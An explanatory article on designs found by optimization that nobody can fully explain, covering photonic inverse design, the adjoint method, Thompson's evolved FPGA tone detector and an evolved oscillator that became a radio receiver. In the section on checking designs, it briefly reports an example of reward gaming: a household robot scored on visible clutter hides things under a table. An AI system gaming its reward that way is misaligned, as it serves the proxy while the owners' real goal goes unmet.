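# Engineered artifacts designed by optimization that humans cannot explain

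## What it means for a design to work without an explanation

Since the 1990s, engineers have used computers to find designs as well as to check them. They specify what a device must do, and a program generates candidate designs, scores them and modifies them until one scores well enough. Engineers have produced circuits, antennas, optical components, chip layouts and structural parts this way. Many of these work well, but in some cases nobody can fully explain why they have the form they do.

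One example is the wavelength demultiplexer, a component that takes the data streams carried by an optical fiber, each on its own wavelength of light, and sorts them into separate channels. On a silicon chip, an engineer would usually build it from standard elements such as rings or gratings, each tuned to a wavelength. A search instead produces a patch of silicon a few micrometers across with an irregular pattern of holes. Mixed light enters on one side and leaves sorted on the other. In *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems*, a review from Stanford University, Schul, Mason and colleagues (2026) trace the device back to a first demonstration in 2015 and report that Google has since made a four-channel version that performed consistently across 34 chips. But nobody assigned a function to any of the holes, and there is little an engineer can say about what a particular hole is for.

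The physics of light in silicon is well established, and a computer can calculate the field at every point in the pattern, so it would be misleading to call the device a mystery.

### Three things that can be missing

People use "unexplained" for at least three situations, and they often run them together.

Sometimes nobody knows which physical effect a device uses. The standard example is Adrian Thompson's 1996 tone-detecting circuit, although analysts later worked out most of it, leaving one small effect in its timing unidentified. An evolved oscillator also puzzled its makers until they found that it was a radio receiver and identified the signal it was picking up. Both circuits came from searches that tested every candidate on real hardware, which let them exploit unmodeled physics, the real effects that the designers' model leaves out. A search inside a simulator cannot do this because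 a simulator contains only the effects its programmers put into it.

Far more often, the physics is familiar and a computer can simulate the device, but nobody has a functional decomposition of it, an account of the device as parts that each have their own job. Engineers normally design from such an account. *The Functional Modelling Account of Stone and Wood* (Vermaas, 2007) uses the example of an electric popcorn popper. The designer starts with the overall function, popping corn, and draws it as a box. Corn kernels, butter, air and electricity go in, and outputs such as popcorn, melted butter and warm air come out. The designer then breaks the box into chains of smaller operations, choosing each from a fixed list of verbs such as convert, store and guide, and aiming for steps small enough for a known component to carry out. *Functional Decomposition in Engineering* (Van Eck et al., 2008)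 finds no consensus among the several rival procedures for doing this, but all of them go from the function of the whole to the functions of parts. The resulting decomposition explains how the popper works, so when it stops popping, a repairer can ask whether the heater or the fan has failed.

The demultiplexer has no parts with separate jobs, such as a heater or a fan. Light spreads through the whole patch, scatters off the holes and interferes with itself, and these effects together do the sorting. The same is true of other computed photonic devices and metamaterials, the evolved antenna that NASA flew on its Space Technology 5 satellites, and the pixelated radio chips of 2026. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) describes the passive parts of these chips as "known to work" and notes that few people have studied how. Such designs can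 later be partly explained. Zhou and Sengupta had a language model draw up approximate equivalent circuits for these layouts, which is a kind of decomposition.

Vermaas criticizes the model of the popcorn popper for including an operation that distributes acoustic energy, or noise, which quite possibly neither the customer nor the designer cared about. Vermaas therefore suggests that only the flows somebody intends should count as functions, and that the rest is behavior. On a strict reading, a device produced by a search has only its overall function, because nobody intended anything in particular of its pieces. An analyst who later identifies parts in it is describing its behavior, which may well be enough for someone who wants to repair the device.

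The gap is smaller for load-bearing parts shaped by topology optimization and for the chip layouts of Google's AlphaChip system. Anyone can see that a bracket carries load along its struts, or that short wires help a chip. But nobody can supply the design rationale, the reasons a particular strut forks where it does or a particular memory block sits where it does. Lee (1992), in *Design Rationale Management Research*, reports the computer scientist Tom Gruber's short definition of a rationale as an explanation of why an artifact "is designed as it is". Fuller definitions add the alternatives the designers considered and the trade-offs they weighed.

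Lee also lists ways to produce a rationale. Designers can record their deliberations as they go or reconstruct them afterward, or someone can generate reasons from general knowledge of the field. A search records only candidates and their scores, and it involves no deliberations to reconstruct. That leaves the last option, in which an analyst works out afterward what a feature does and offers that as the reason for it. Ordinary engineering also loses rationales, because designers dislike stopping to write down their reasons. Many hand-drawn products must have features that nobody can explain any more, though somebody once could have.

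### How a search finds a design

A search adjusts design variables, the numbers that define the form, to try to maximize or minimize an objective function, a number that represents what the engineer wants. For a two-channel demultiplexer, the objective might be the share of each wavelength that leaves by the correct exit minus the share that leaves by the wrong one. Engineers use the term inverse design for starting with the desired behavior and computing a geometry that produces it.

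There are too many possible geometries to try them all. Schul and colleagues consider a cube of material 2 micrometers on a side, divided into 20-nanometer cells. Each of the 100 × 100 × 100 cells is either filled or empty, which gives 2^1,000,000 possible designs. The methods differ in how they choose which design to try next.

An evolutionary algorithm varies candidates at random, keeps the better ones and repeats. It might begin with a hundred random layouts, score them all, drop the worst, and fill the next batch with slightly altered copies of the best, sometimes splicing two of them together. For a radio component on a grid of tiles, an alteration can be as small as changing one tile from metal to empty. The algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, which can come from a simulator or from a real chip on a bench (engineers call the latter intrinsic evolution). However, Kia (2026)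 notes in the tutorial *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* that for methods that use only scores, the number of trials grows rapidly with the number of variables, which rules them out for the largest problems.

Reinforcement learning also proceeds by trial and error, but it improves a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns, over repeated attempts, to maximize a numerical reward. In chip layout, an action can be placing one block, and the agent receives the reward after a program scores the completed layout. The policy is usually a neural network. After training, nobody can readily explain either the layout or the network that produced it.

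Both methods can require scoring many thousands of designs, and one full simulation of an electromagnetic field may take minutes or hours. So engineers often replace the simulation with a surrogate model, a fast learned or fitted approximation. In the optical work that *Machine Learning to Foundation Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews, the surrogate is typically a neural network. Researchers train it on structures they have already simulated, and it predicts the response of new ones far faster than a solver could. But as Yang and colleagues point out, these predictions interpolate between the training examples. A search tends to push toward unusual designs, where training examples are likely to be sparse.

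Gradient search uses each step more efficiently. If the objective is pictured as height in a landscape with one direction for every design variable, the gradient is the list of slopes, one per direction. The program takes a small step uphill, recalculates the slopes and repeats. Slopes only make sense if the variables can change smoothly, so the program usually lets each cell hold a fictitious material partway between silicon and air, and later forces it to one or the other. Schul and colleagues put a typical run at several hundred steps. The run stops at a local optimum, a peak from which every small step leads down, and the starting point can determine which peak it reaches. Topology optimization commonly uses the same approach to compute where in a given space to put material and where to leave holes.

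### The adjoint method

The method of finite differences finds a slope by changing one variable slightly, simulating again and measuring how much the objective changes. With 10,000 variables, each step uphill takes 10,001 simulations, one of the current design and one for each changed variable. The adjoint method finds all the slopes with two simulations.

Write the simulation as a system of linear equations:

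A(p) x = b

Here p is the list of design variables, the matrix A holds the physics together with the material in each cell, b is the source (the incoming light), and x is the field that the simulation solves for. The objective is f(x). It depends on p only through x, which is why its slopes are expensive. Keep b fixed and change one variable, pᵢ, very slightly. The equation must still hold afterward, so differentiating both sides gives

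(∂A/∂pᵢ) x + A (∂x/∂pᵢ) = 0, and therefore ∂x/∂pᵢ = −A⁻¹ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x.

The chain rule then gives the slope of the objective:

df/dpᵢ = (∂f/∂x)(∂x/∂pᵢ) = −(∂f/∂x) A⁻¹ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x

Everything now depends on the order of multiplication. Working from the right means a new solve with A for each of the 10,000 variables. But the piece on the left, (∂f/∂x) A⁻¹, has no i in it. It is the same for every variable, so the program can compute it once. Call it λᵀ. Then

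Aᵀ λ = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ and df/dpᵢ = −λᵀ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x.

Solving for λ takes about as much computation as the original simulation. Each slope then takes only a small multiplication, because changing one cell alters few entries of A. The method is easy to check when A is a single number p and f is x itself. Then x = b/p, and calculus gives a slope of −b/p². The adjoint equation is pλ = 1, so λ = 1/p, and −λ · 1 · x is also −b/p².

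Kia derives the general version, which also covers nonlinear equations, and puts the minus sign inside λ. If the source also depends on the design, the formula gains a term λᵀ(∂b/∂pᵢ), as in *Merging automatic differentiation and the adjoint method for photonic inverse design* (2023). The number of solves is the same well outside optics. For stellarators, a type of fusion device, *Adjoint methods for stellarator shape optimization and sensitivity analysis* (2020) states that N variables require two solves with the adjoint method and at least N + 1 with finite differences.

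If one simulation takes ten minutes, a single step with 10,000 variables takes twenty minutes by the adjoint method and about ten weeks by finite differences. A run of 300 steps takes roughly four days with the adjoint method and 57 years with finite differences.

In optics, Schul and colleagues describe the second simulation as light sent backward through the structure from a source built out of the desired output. The slope at each cell is proportional to the product of the forward and backward fields there, so the cells worth changing are those where both fields are strong.

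At every step, the program calculates exactly whether a little more silicon at a given spot would help if everything else stayed the same. These slopes are about as close as the method comes to giving reasons, but together they do not explain the finished object. *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025) points out that they do not directly show a person which of the final features matter most at a given wavelength. A run of 300 steps with 10,000 variables produces three million slopes, which form a complete history of the design but are of no use to a human reader.

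### Why the forms look strange

Human designers divide a problem into parts because nobody can think about 10,000 variables at once. Symmetry and repetition also make a design easier to draw and check. None of this is in the objective function unless somebody puts it there. If one lump of metal cancels an unwanted effect of another on the far side of the grid, the layout scores as well as a tidy one with the same output. Far more untidy layouts than tidy ones probably meet a given specification, so a search will usually find an untidy one. Kia describes the optical results as geometries that "no human designer would propose".

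Researchers who evolve neural networks have tested objectives that do include such a preference. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), networks penalized for their connections evolved modules even though the task stayed the same. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) recounts an experiment in which a network had to detect objects on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. Networks evolved with the connection penalty were more modular and performed better. They also adapted faster. When the experimenters changed the question from "left or right" to "left and right", or the reverse, the modular networks needed as few as 12 generations, while the others needed 222. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that a connection penalty also favors hierarchy, while regularity, the repetition of similar parts, came from separate techniques.

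So the designs are strange partly because of what engineers ask for, and engineers could ask for designs that are easier to understand. It is less clear how far this applies to hardware. These networks were simulated, and a connection in a network is an obvious thing to penalize. It is harder to say what the equivalent penalty would be for a hole in a sheet of silicon.

Part of the answer to the question "why this shape?" is that a different shape would have worked just as well. Yang and colleagues note that quite different geometries can produce similar optical responses, so the design problem generally has many solutions. The one a search returns depends on its starting point and often on random numbers.

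### Checking a design without explaining it

To test the demultiplexer, an engineer sends in light of each wavelength, measures how much arrives at each exit, and compares the results with a standard. The test would be the same for a conventional device made of rings, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the device separates the wavelengths. Simulation doesn't require one either, since the solver applies the equations of electromagnetism cell by cell whatever the pattern.

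An optimized design is only as good as the model or test used to evaluate it. Simulations usually assume the shape as drawn, but manufacturing rounds the corners and etches a little too much or too little. Schul and colleagues say that inverse-designed photonic devices are highly sensitive to such variations. A common precaution is to optimize ideal, over-etched and under-etched versions together. This assumes that all three have the same holes in the same arrangement, but very small features may not survive manufacturing, so the real device can differ from all three. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) presents a method for radio circuit boards and warns that it remains subject to simulation error and is not sufficient validation for fabrication.

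Searching makes this weakness worse. When an engineer designs a filter from textbook elements and then simulates it, the simulation is a largely independent check on the engineer's reasoning. A search uses its simulator thousands of times to choose between candidates, so it tends to favor those whose performance the simulator overestimates. A good final score from the same simulator is therefore weak evidence that the design works. A measurement, or at least a more accurate simulation, is much stronger evidence.

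A test on real hardware includes all the physics, but it covers only the specimen tested, at the room's temperature, for as long as the test lasts. Testing is usually the slowest part of the search, so people keep tests as short as they can.

The objective can also fail to match what the designer wants. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner wants everything put away where it belongs. The reward counts only visible clutter, so a robot that hides things under the table scores well. Engineers take a similar risk whenever they optimize a proxy, a quantity that is easier to compute than the result that matters. Programs that lay out chips, for instance, score each layout by its estimated wire length, because the speed and power of the finished chip take much longer to work out. A surrogate model estimates the quantity the engineer cares about, with some error,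 whereas a proxy is a different quantity, so improving it can stop improving the device even if the program calculates it perfectly.

An explanation would mostly help engineers predict how a device will behave in conditions they haven't tested. Someone who knows that a filter's frequency depends on one capacitor, for example, can predict how heat will affect it. Without that knowledge, engineers have to rely on the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they have shown the device to work. If they understand the physics but not what each part does, they can extend the envelope by rerunning the simulation with the material properties for a higher temperature. But when nobody knows which physical effect the device relies on, they have to heat the device and test it.

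### Four questions to ask of any such design

The first question about such a design is what evaluated the candidates during the search: a real device, a full simulation, a surrogate or a proxy. This determines which errors the search could exploit. The second question is what people understand about the result: the physical effect, what each part does, the reasons for individual features, or only some of these.

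Designs also differ in how they were accepted. A spacecraft part must go through qualification, which uses tests, analysis and manufacturing controls to show that it meets its requirements, and a chip must pass sign-off, a fixed set of checks before production. Other designs in the literature have been through neither, and the only evidence that they work is a measurement in the laboratory that made them.

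Finally, conditions can change. The temperature drifts, a crack appears, a second factory takes over production, or a customer wants the same device for a slightly different frequency. With a conventional design, an engineer would then turn to the explanation of how it works.

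## Adrian Thompson's evolved tone-detecting circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a small circuit, testing every candidate on a real chip. The finished circuit could distinguish a high tone from a low one, but at first no one, including Thompson, could explain how. Thompson and a colleague later published an analysis, but popular accounts often leave it out or get the details wrong.

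### The chip and the rules for using it

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user can change. It has a grid of small cells and a memory. The bits in the memory determine what each cell computes and where it gets its inputs, so loading new bits produces a different circuit. Taubes (1998), in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, explains that makers of telecommunications equipment put FPGAs in prototypes and early products so they could fix bugs without paying for new chips.

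The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has 4,096 cells in a 64 × 64 grid. Thompson writes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that each cell connects to its four neighbors and computes a simple logical function, such as AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. All the connections inside the chip run one way, so no setting of the bits can join two outputs and damage it. That made the chip suitable for a search that began with random bits.

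Each cell consists of transistors, and its output voltage can take any value between the levels that engineers treat as 0 and 1. The cells amplify so strongly that the output normally swings fully high or fully low within a few nanoseconds, but until it settles, it is neither 0 nor 1. This becomes a problem when a signal can loop back to the cell it came from, because the cell's input may then change before its output has settled. Digital designers therefore let feedback loops act only at fixed moments, usually the ticks of a clock, spaced far enough apart for every cell to settle.

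An engineer who follows this rule can treat the whole chip as logic and ignore the transistors. Thompson points out that without such rules, a designer would have to work from the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit and all their effects on one another. Nobody can do that on paper, so designers restrict how the parts may interact. Thompson wanted to see what a search would find without these restrictions, so he provided no clock and allowed feedback loops anywhere.

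### The task and the search

The circuit had to distinguish between 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves by outputting a steady 5 volts for one frequency and a steady 0 volts for the other.

A circuit with a clock could easily tell the two tones apart by counting the ticks in each cycle, since the slower tone would have ten times as many. Thompson's circuit had no clock and only 100 cells, a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, each of which responds in less than 5 nanoseconds. A signal passing through all 100 in turn would take at most half a microsecond, but even the faster tone stays high for about 50 microseconds at a time. The circuit also couldn't use resistors and capacitors outside the chip to time the signal. Thompson recalls that many people thought the task was impossible.

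A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described each candidate circuit. That allows 2^1,800 possible circuits, a number with 542 digits. The search would try at most about 250,000 of them. It began with 50 random strings. After scoring them, the program copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred 49 new strings from parents it chose at random, with a preference for high scorers. On average, the best circuit had twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The program spliced two parents together in 70 percent of cases, and it also flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

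To test a candidate, the computer reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency. It shuffled their order every time, so a circuit could not score well by switching its output on a fixed schedule. A separate device called an integrator added up the output voltage over each tone, giving a reading i that is proportional to the average voltage. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

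| k₁ × (sum of i over the five 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i over the five 10 kHz tones) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output for one tone was far from its average output for the other. Because the score used the absolute value, marked by the vertical bars, either tone could give the high output. Thompson reasoned that the more solutions a search can accept, the easier it is to find one.

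The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected a flaw in the measurement. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so both averages should be equal and the score should be zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. With both constants set to 1, copying earned a small score, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson measured the error and canceled it by setting k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, a difference of less than 1 percent.

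An earlier experiment, which tested only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, failed. Thompson attributes the later success partly to a score that reflected very small improvements, which mattered because none of the circuits could do the task at all at first.

Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, at 5 seconds per candidate, takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. This is consistent with the two to three weeks Thompson reports for the whole experiment, which included time for calculating and saving data. Thompson worked on another project while it ran.

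### How the circuit developed

The best of the 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whichever tone was playing. It scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit copied its input but added a rapid ripple to the high part of the wave. The ripple was faster than the chip could switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage only wavered slightly below its normal high level.

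By generation 650 the output stayed mostly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. At generation 1100 the response to 1 kHz was almost perfect. An engineer might well have kept that half of the circuit and worked on the other half, but the search selected circuits only by their total score. By generation 1400 the clean response to 1 kHz was gone. The output was now mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very irregular waveforms. Thompson says that those at generation 2550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

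At generation 2800 the output had changed to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only remaining fault was rapid flickering on the higher tone. The output looked correct on an oscilloscope by generation 3500, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4100. Another 1,000 generations brought no visible change. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5000 as the result.

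### The cells with no path to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing every path that led to the output ruled out about half the cells and wires. Next, a program picked a cell at random, clamped it by holding its output at a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another.

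These tests were longer than those in the original search, but some cells in the top-left corner had effects too small to detect one at a time. When the program had clamped them all, the circuit performed noticeably worse. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change, looking for stray spikes. In the end he could clamp 68 of the 100 cells at once without affecting the circuit's behavior, leaving 32 unclamped.

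A few of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output, but clamping them still made the circuit perform worse. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner added a few unwanted pulses or slightly delayed the output when the tone changed. Clamping one near the bottom right severely disrupted the output. Two active signals passed through that cell, but it did not pass on the value it computed itself. Thompson suggested that the cells might interact through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one conductor disturbs another nearby.

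### Other silicon and other temperatures

Thompson suspected that the circuit depended on the particular piece of silicon it had evolved on. FPGAs of the same model do differ measurably. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four modern chips of one model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6 percent. Thompson's circuit had no clock, so it lacked the spare time in each clock cycle that lets clocked designs tolerate such differences.

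When Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type. To address this, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

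Temperature changed which frequencies the circuit could separate. At 31.2 °C, about the temperature during the search, the output was steadily low below 1.6 kHz and steadily high above 4.5 kHz. Between those frequencies it alternated rapidly, spending more time high as the frequency rose. The two test tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, lay well outside this band. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Heating moved the band to higher frequencies, until the output occasionally dropped to zero during the 10 kHz tone. Cooling moved the band to lower frequencies and caused errors on the 1 kHz tone.

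The circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, the same range it was exposed to during the evolutionary search. Conventional microprocessors typically work from −20 °C to 80 °C, according to *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997). The narrow range did not surprise Thompson, because the circuit's only timing reference was the natural behavior of its components, which changes with temperature.

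### The 1999 analysis

In 1997 Thompson thought the feedback loops might be producing delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original. But he also told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, was building equipment to measure voltages in evolved circuits directly, because the FPGA gave only digital access to its cells. In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published an analysis that explained most of the circuit and contradicted the idea of interfering copies.

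They started by assuming, provisionally, that every cell was an ordinary logic gate. This let them redraw the cells as a logic diagram with three parts, labeled A, B and C. All three contained feedback loops that broke the digital design rules.

However, the loops in A and B also contained gates in which one input can determine the output regardless of the others. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever any input is 0. Thompson and Layzell found that when the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. Both parts settle into fixed values within 20 nanoseconds and hold them until the input goes low again.

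Part C contains a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two inputs. While B is static, the multiplexer selects its own output, which returns to it unchanged after about 9 nanoseconds, so the loop holds its current value. This loop also supplies the whole circuit's output, which is why that output stays steady between decisions.

They next found that the output changes only just after the input falls from high to low. The circuit also responds correctly to a single pulse. A pulse of about 50 microseconds (the high half of a 10 kHz cycle) makes the output go high, and one of about 500 microseconds (the high half of a 1 kHz cycle) makes it go low. The time between pulses has no effect as long as it is at least 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit measures the length of a pulse, although Thompson's test only required it to distinguish two continuous tones.

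The output takes its correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. But A and B have been static since the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse, and C is static too. The pulse's length somehow affects the result even though no part of the circuit appears to be active during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages change, fell back to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time. This sometimes disturbed or stopped the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity during the pulse. Finally, they built a detector from two spare cells to look for electrical spikes too brief to reach a pin, and it detected none in any loop.

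They also tried to reproduce the circuit. A computer simulation never distinguished the pulses, however they varied its delays and stray capacitances, though it did confirm that the circuit becomes static within a few tens of nanoseconds. They then built the circuit from separate chips, imitating the way the FPGA implements its gates and the relative delays between them, but that version didn't work either.

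Thompson and Layzell also used the record of the search to study the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its own immediate ancestor always oscillated at the slower rate. Yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should have made no difference, such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. Because the loops were the same in both, this was further evidence against spikes circulating in them.

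Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When the input falls, A leaves its static state and begins to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C use the difference during the first 100 nanoseconds to set the output, and C then holds it steady while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating. They could reproduce this part of the process in simulation.

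It also accounts for the cells with no path to the output. The result depends on very precise delays in the signals from A to B and C, and all of these cells lie on or next to the paths those signals take. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells on the chip. Thompson and Layzell concluded that the cells fine-tune the delays, but did not establish how they physically do so.

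### What remains unexplained

Something in the chip must differ after a short pulse and after a long one, causing part A to start in a different state. Thompson and Layzell ruled out ordinary circuit activity, including brief spikes and slow beats between faster oscillations. They also ruled out heat from the chip itself and metastability, in which a gate's output stays between 0 and 1 for a time.

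They guessed that parasitic capacitance was responsible. Any two conductors close together can store a little charge, even if nobody meant them to form a capacitor. Suppose this charge leaks away while the input is high, with a time constant of 100 microseconds (an arbitrary figure for illustration). About 61 percent would remain after a 50-microsecond pulse and less than 1 percent after a 500-microsecond one. That difference could determine which oscillation part A entered, even if every gate stayed static during the pulse.

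The effect of temperature fits this guess. Charge in silicon generally leaks faster when hot, so a shorter pulse would count as long, and the circuit would switch at a higher frequency, as Thompson observed. But many other properties of a chip change with temperature, so this is weak support. Nobody has identified the capacitance, and Thompson and Layzell said they could not be sure of it.

Thompson and Layzell were more confident about the circuit's long-term behavior. Even without knowing the timing effect, they judged it highly unlikely that the circuit would run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently. Simple systems with feedback can do this, and a five-second test during the search would almost certainly miss it. But in this circuit, every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates back into a stable logic state. With a 1 kHz tone this happens a thousand times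 a second, so irregular behavior cannot build up over hours or days.

This argument does not cover aging. If the unidentified effect changes as the chip ages, the frequencies the circuit separates could drift, much as they do with temperature. An engineer would need to know what the effect is to estimate that drift.

### Magnetic fields, radio signals and quantum effects

Many retellings attribute the circuit's behavior to something more exotic. Taubes described cells that could in effect broadcast radio signals to each other, which was a fair account in 1998, when electromagnetic coupling was Thompson's leading explanation. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports that the disconnected cells most likely worked through magnetic flux, but the analysis had then been in print for eight years. Some kind of coupling may still be how the disconnected cells alter the delays,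 but it was never shown to be how the circuit measures time. Those cells only adjust a process that takes place elsewhere.

Other details have also changed in the retelling. Damn Interesting says the circuit used 37 cells and that disabling any one of five disconnected cells stopped it from telling the tones apart. The 37 probably comes from Davidson's earlier count of 32 essential cells and "a further five". But Thompson's total of 32 already includes the disconnected cells, and clamping most of those had only minor effects.

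The idea of a quantum effect seems to have even less support. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) wondered whether "quantum activities" in FPGAs might be involved. All transistors depend on quantum physics, but nothing in the experiments suggests a special quantum effect in this circuit.

### The loss of the chip and the 2022 replication

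For many years other researchers could not easily repeat the experiment, because Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series soon afterward. H. Azmi (2003), in *Regarding XC6216*, asked an internet newsgroup for the chip's data sheet, and Peter Alfke of Xilinx replied that the company had none left. Xilinx had found no customers who wanted the chip in volume and little interest outside universities.

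Newer FPGAs could not replace the XC6200 series because their manufacturers did not publish the format of the bitstream, the file that configures the chip. Xilinx had fully documented the XC6200 format, so Thompson knew what each bit did. Whitley and colleagues say that manufacturers kept the newer formats secret, and often encrypted them, for reasons of cost and security. Other researchers have blamed the decline of this kind of work on slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits, but Whitley and colleagues give more weight to the loss of the hardware.

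The situation changed in 2015, when programmers at Project IceStorm worked out and published the bitstream format of the iCE40, a cheap FPGA from Lattice. They had no particular interest in evolving circuits, and chose the iCE40 because its simple, regular structure made it easier to document.

Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve an oscillator in a 6 × 16 block of cells, where Thompson had used a 10 × 10 corner. Like Thompson's circuit, the oscillator depended on the individual chip. It produced no output on two other chips of the same model and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. They were still trying to evolve a tone detector when they wrote their paper. Loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds, compared with a negligible time in Thompson's experiment.

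*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful replication. The researchers mapped the structure of the XC6200 onto an iCE40 and evolved a circuit that distinguished two tones. Their method could load new configurations more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches. The result is good evidence that evolutionary search can solve this task on more than one make of chip.

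An experiment on an iCE40 cannot identify the timing effect in Thompson's circuit, because the iCE40 is a different chip and a circuit on it may work differently. Settling that question would require an XC6216, the chip Thompson used. One participant in the 2003 newsgroup discussion mentioned still having a bag of them.

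## The evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio receiver

While the tone detector was still unexplained, Paul Layzell was building the evolvable motherboard, a circuit board that let an evolutionary algorithm wire ordinary components together in almost any way and let a person probe the connections afterward. Layzell used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that turn a steady power supply into a repeating signal. Some of the circuits that scored well were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory instead of oscillating.

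### The board

*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches. Components such as transistors sit on plug-in boards attached to the lines of the grid, and each switch can join two lines. Layzell estimates that this allows 10^420 circuits, most of them useless because they connect every wire to every other.

Random wiring can also short-circuit the power supply. Layzell arranged the supply so that any direct short would pass through at least two switches, each of which had a resistance of more than 50 ohms and could carry about 25 milliamps. At 2.5 volts, a short would draw less than 25 milliamps, so it could not burn out the board.

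The switches behave like small resistors, but they also have a little capacitance and inductance, which an evolved circuit can use. A probe can reach either side of a switch but not the circuitry inside it.

### The task and the score

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe an experiment to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Slower oscillations need larger capacitor or resistor values, and large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Thompson's circuit had given reason to think that a search might find another way to set the timing.

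A network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages are set precisely, which almost never happens by chance. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation in preliminary experiments, the search could not get started. Layzell therefore gave credit for any output, even noise. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average size of the output and f is its average frequency, taken from 20 readings 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest of those frequency readings are f_min and f_max, so f_min/f_max is 1 when the frequency is steady and smaller when it varies. The final bracket is largest when f equals the target, and k is a scaling constant.

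If the frequency was 60 Hz or less, the score equaled a. Layzell added this rule because Britain's electricity supply alternates at 50 Hz, and its hum can leak into a circuit and look like an oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts.

### Finding the radio

Other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they produced weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The device that measured frequency responded to anything above 10 millivolts, so it registered these signals. They also stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of readings to score well.

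Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. A receiver needs an antenna, and the metal tracks on the circuit board served as one. A receiver also needs an input that draws almost no current, because drawing more would weaken the already faint signal. The tracks led to an open switch whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms kept the current low.

In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high when someone held a hand near the board, and fell if that person was grounded. This is good evidence that the input was sensitive. The evidence that the radio waves came from the PCs is less direct, because Bird and Layzell do not report switching off the PCs to see whether the signal disappeared.

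The story has become simpler in later accounts. Bird and Layzell refer to several circuits and say only that their fitness was high. Dharna and colleagues describe one circuit with a near-perfect score, and Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) also singles out one circuit.

### What the test left uncontrolled

Layzell wanted circuits that generate a 25 kHz signal, but the equipment could only measure whether a suitable signal appeared at the output. In a room with no other source, a circuit would have had to generate the signal itself to pass. The test excluded mains hum, but it did not keep other radio signals away from the board or vary them between trials.

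A metal enclosure around the board would have blocked most of those signals. Switching the PCs on and off at random would also have helped, because a circuit that relied on them would have scored well in some trials and badly in others. A longer measurement might have revealed the wandering frequency.

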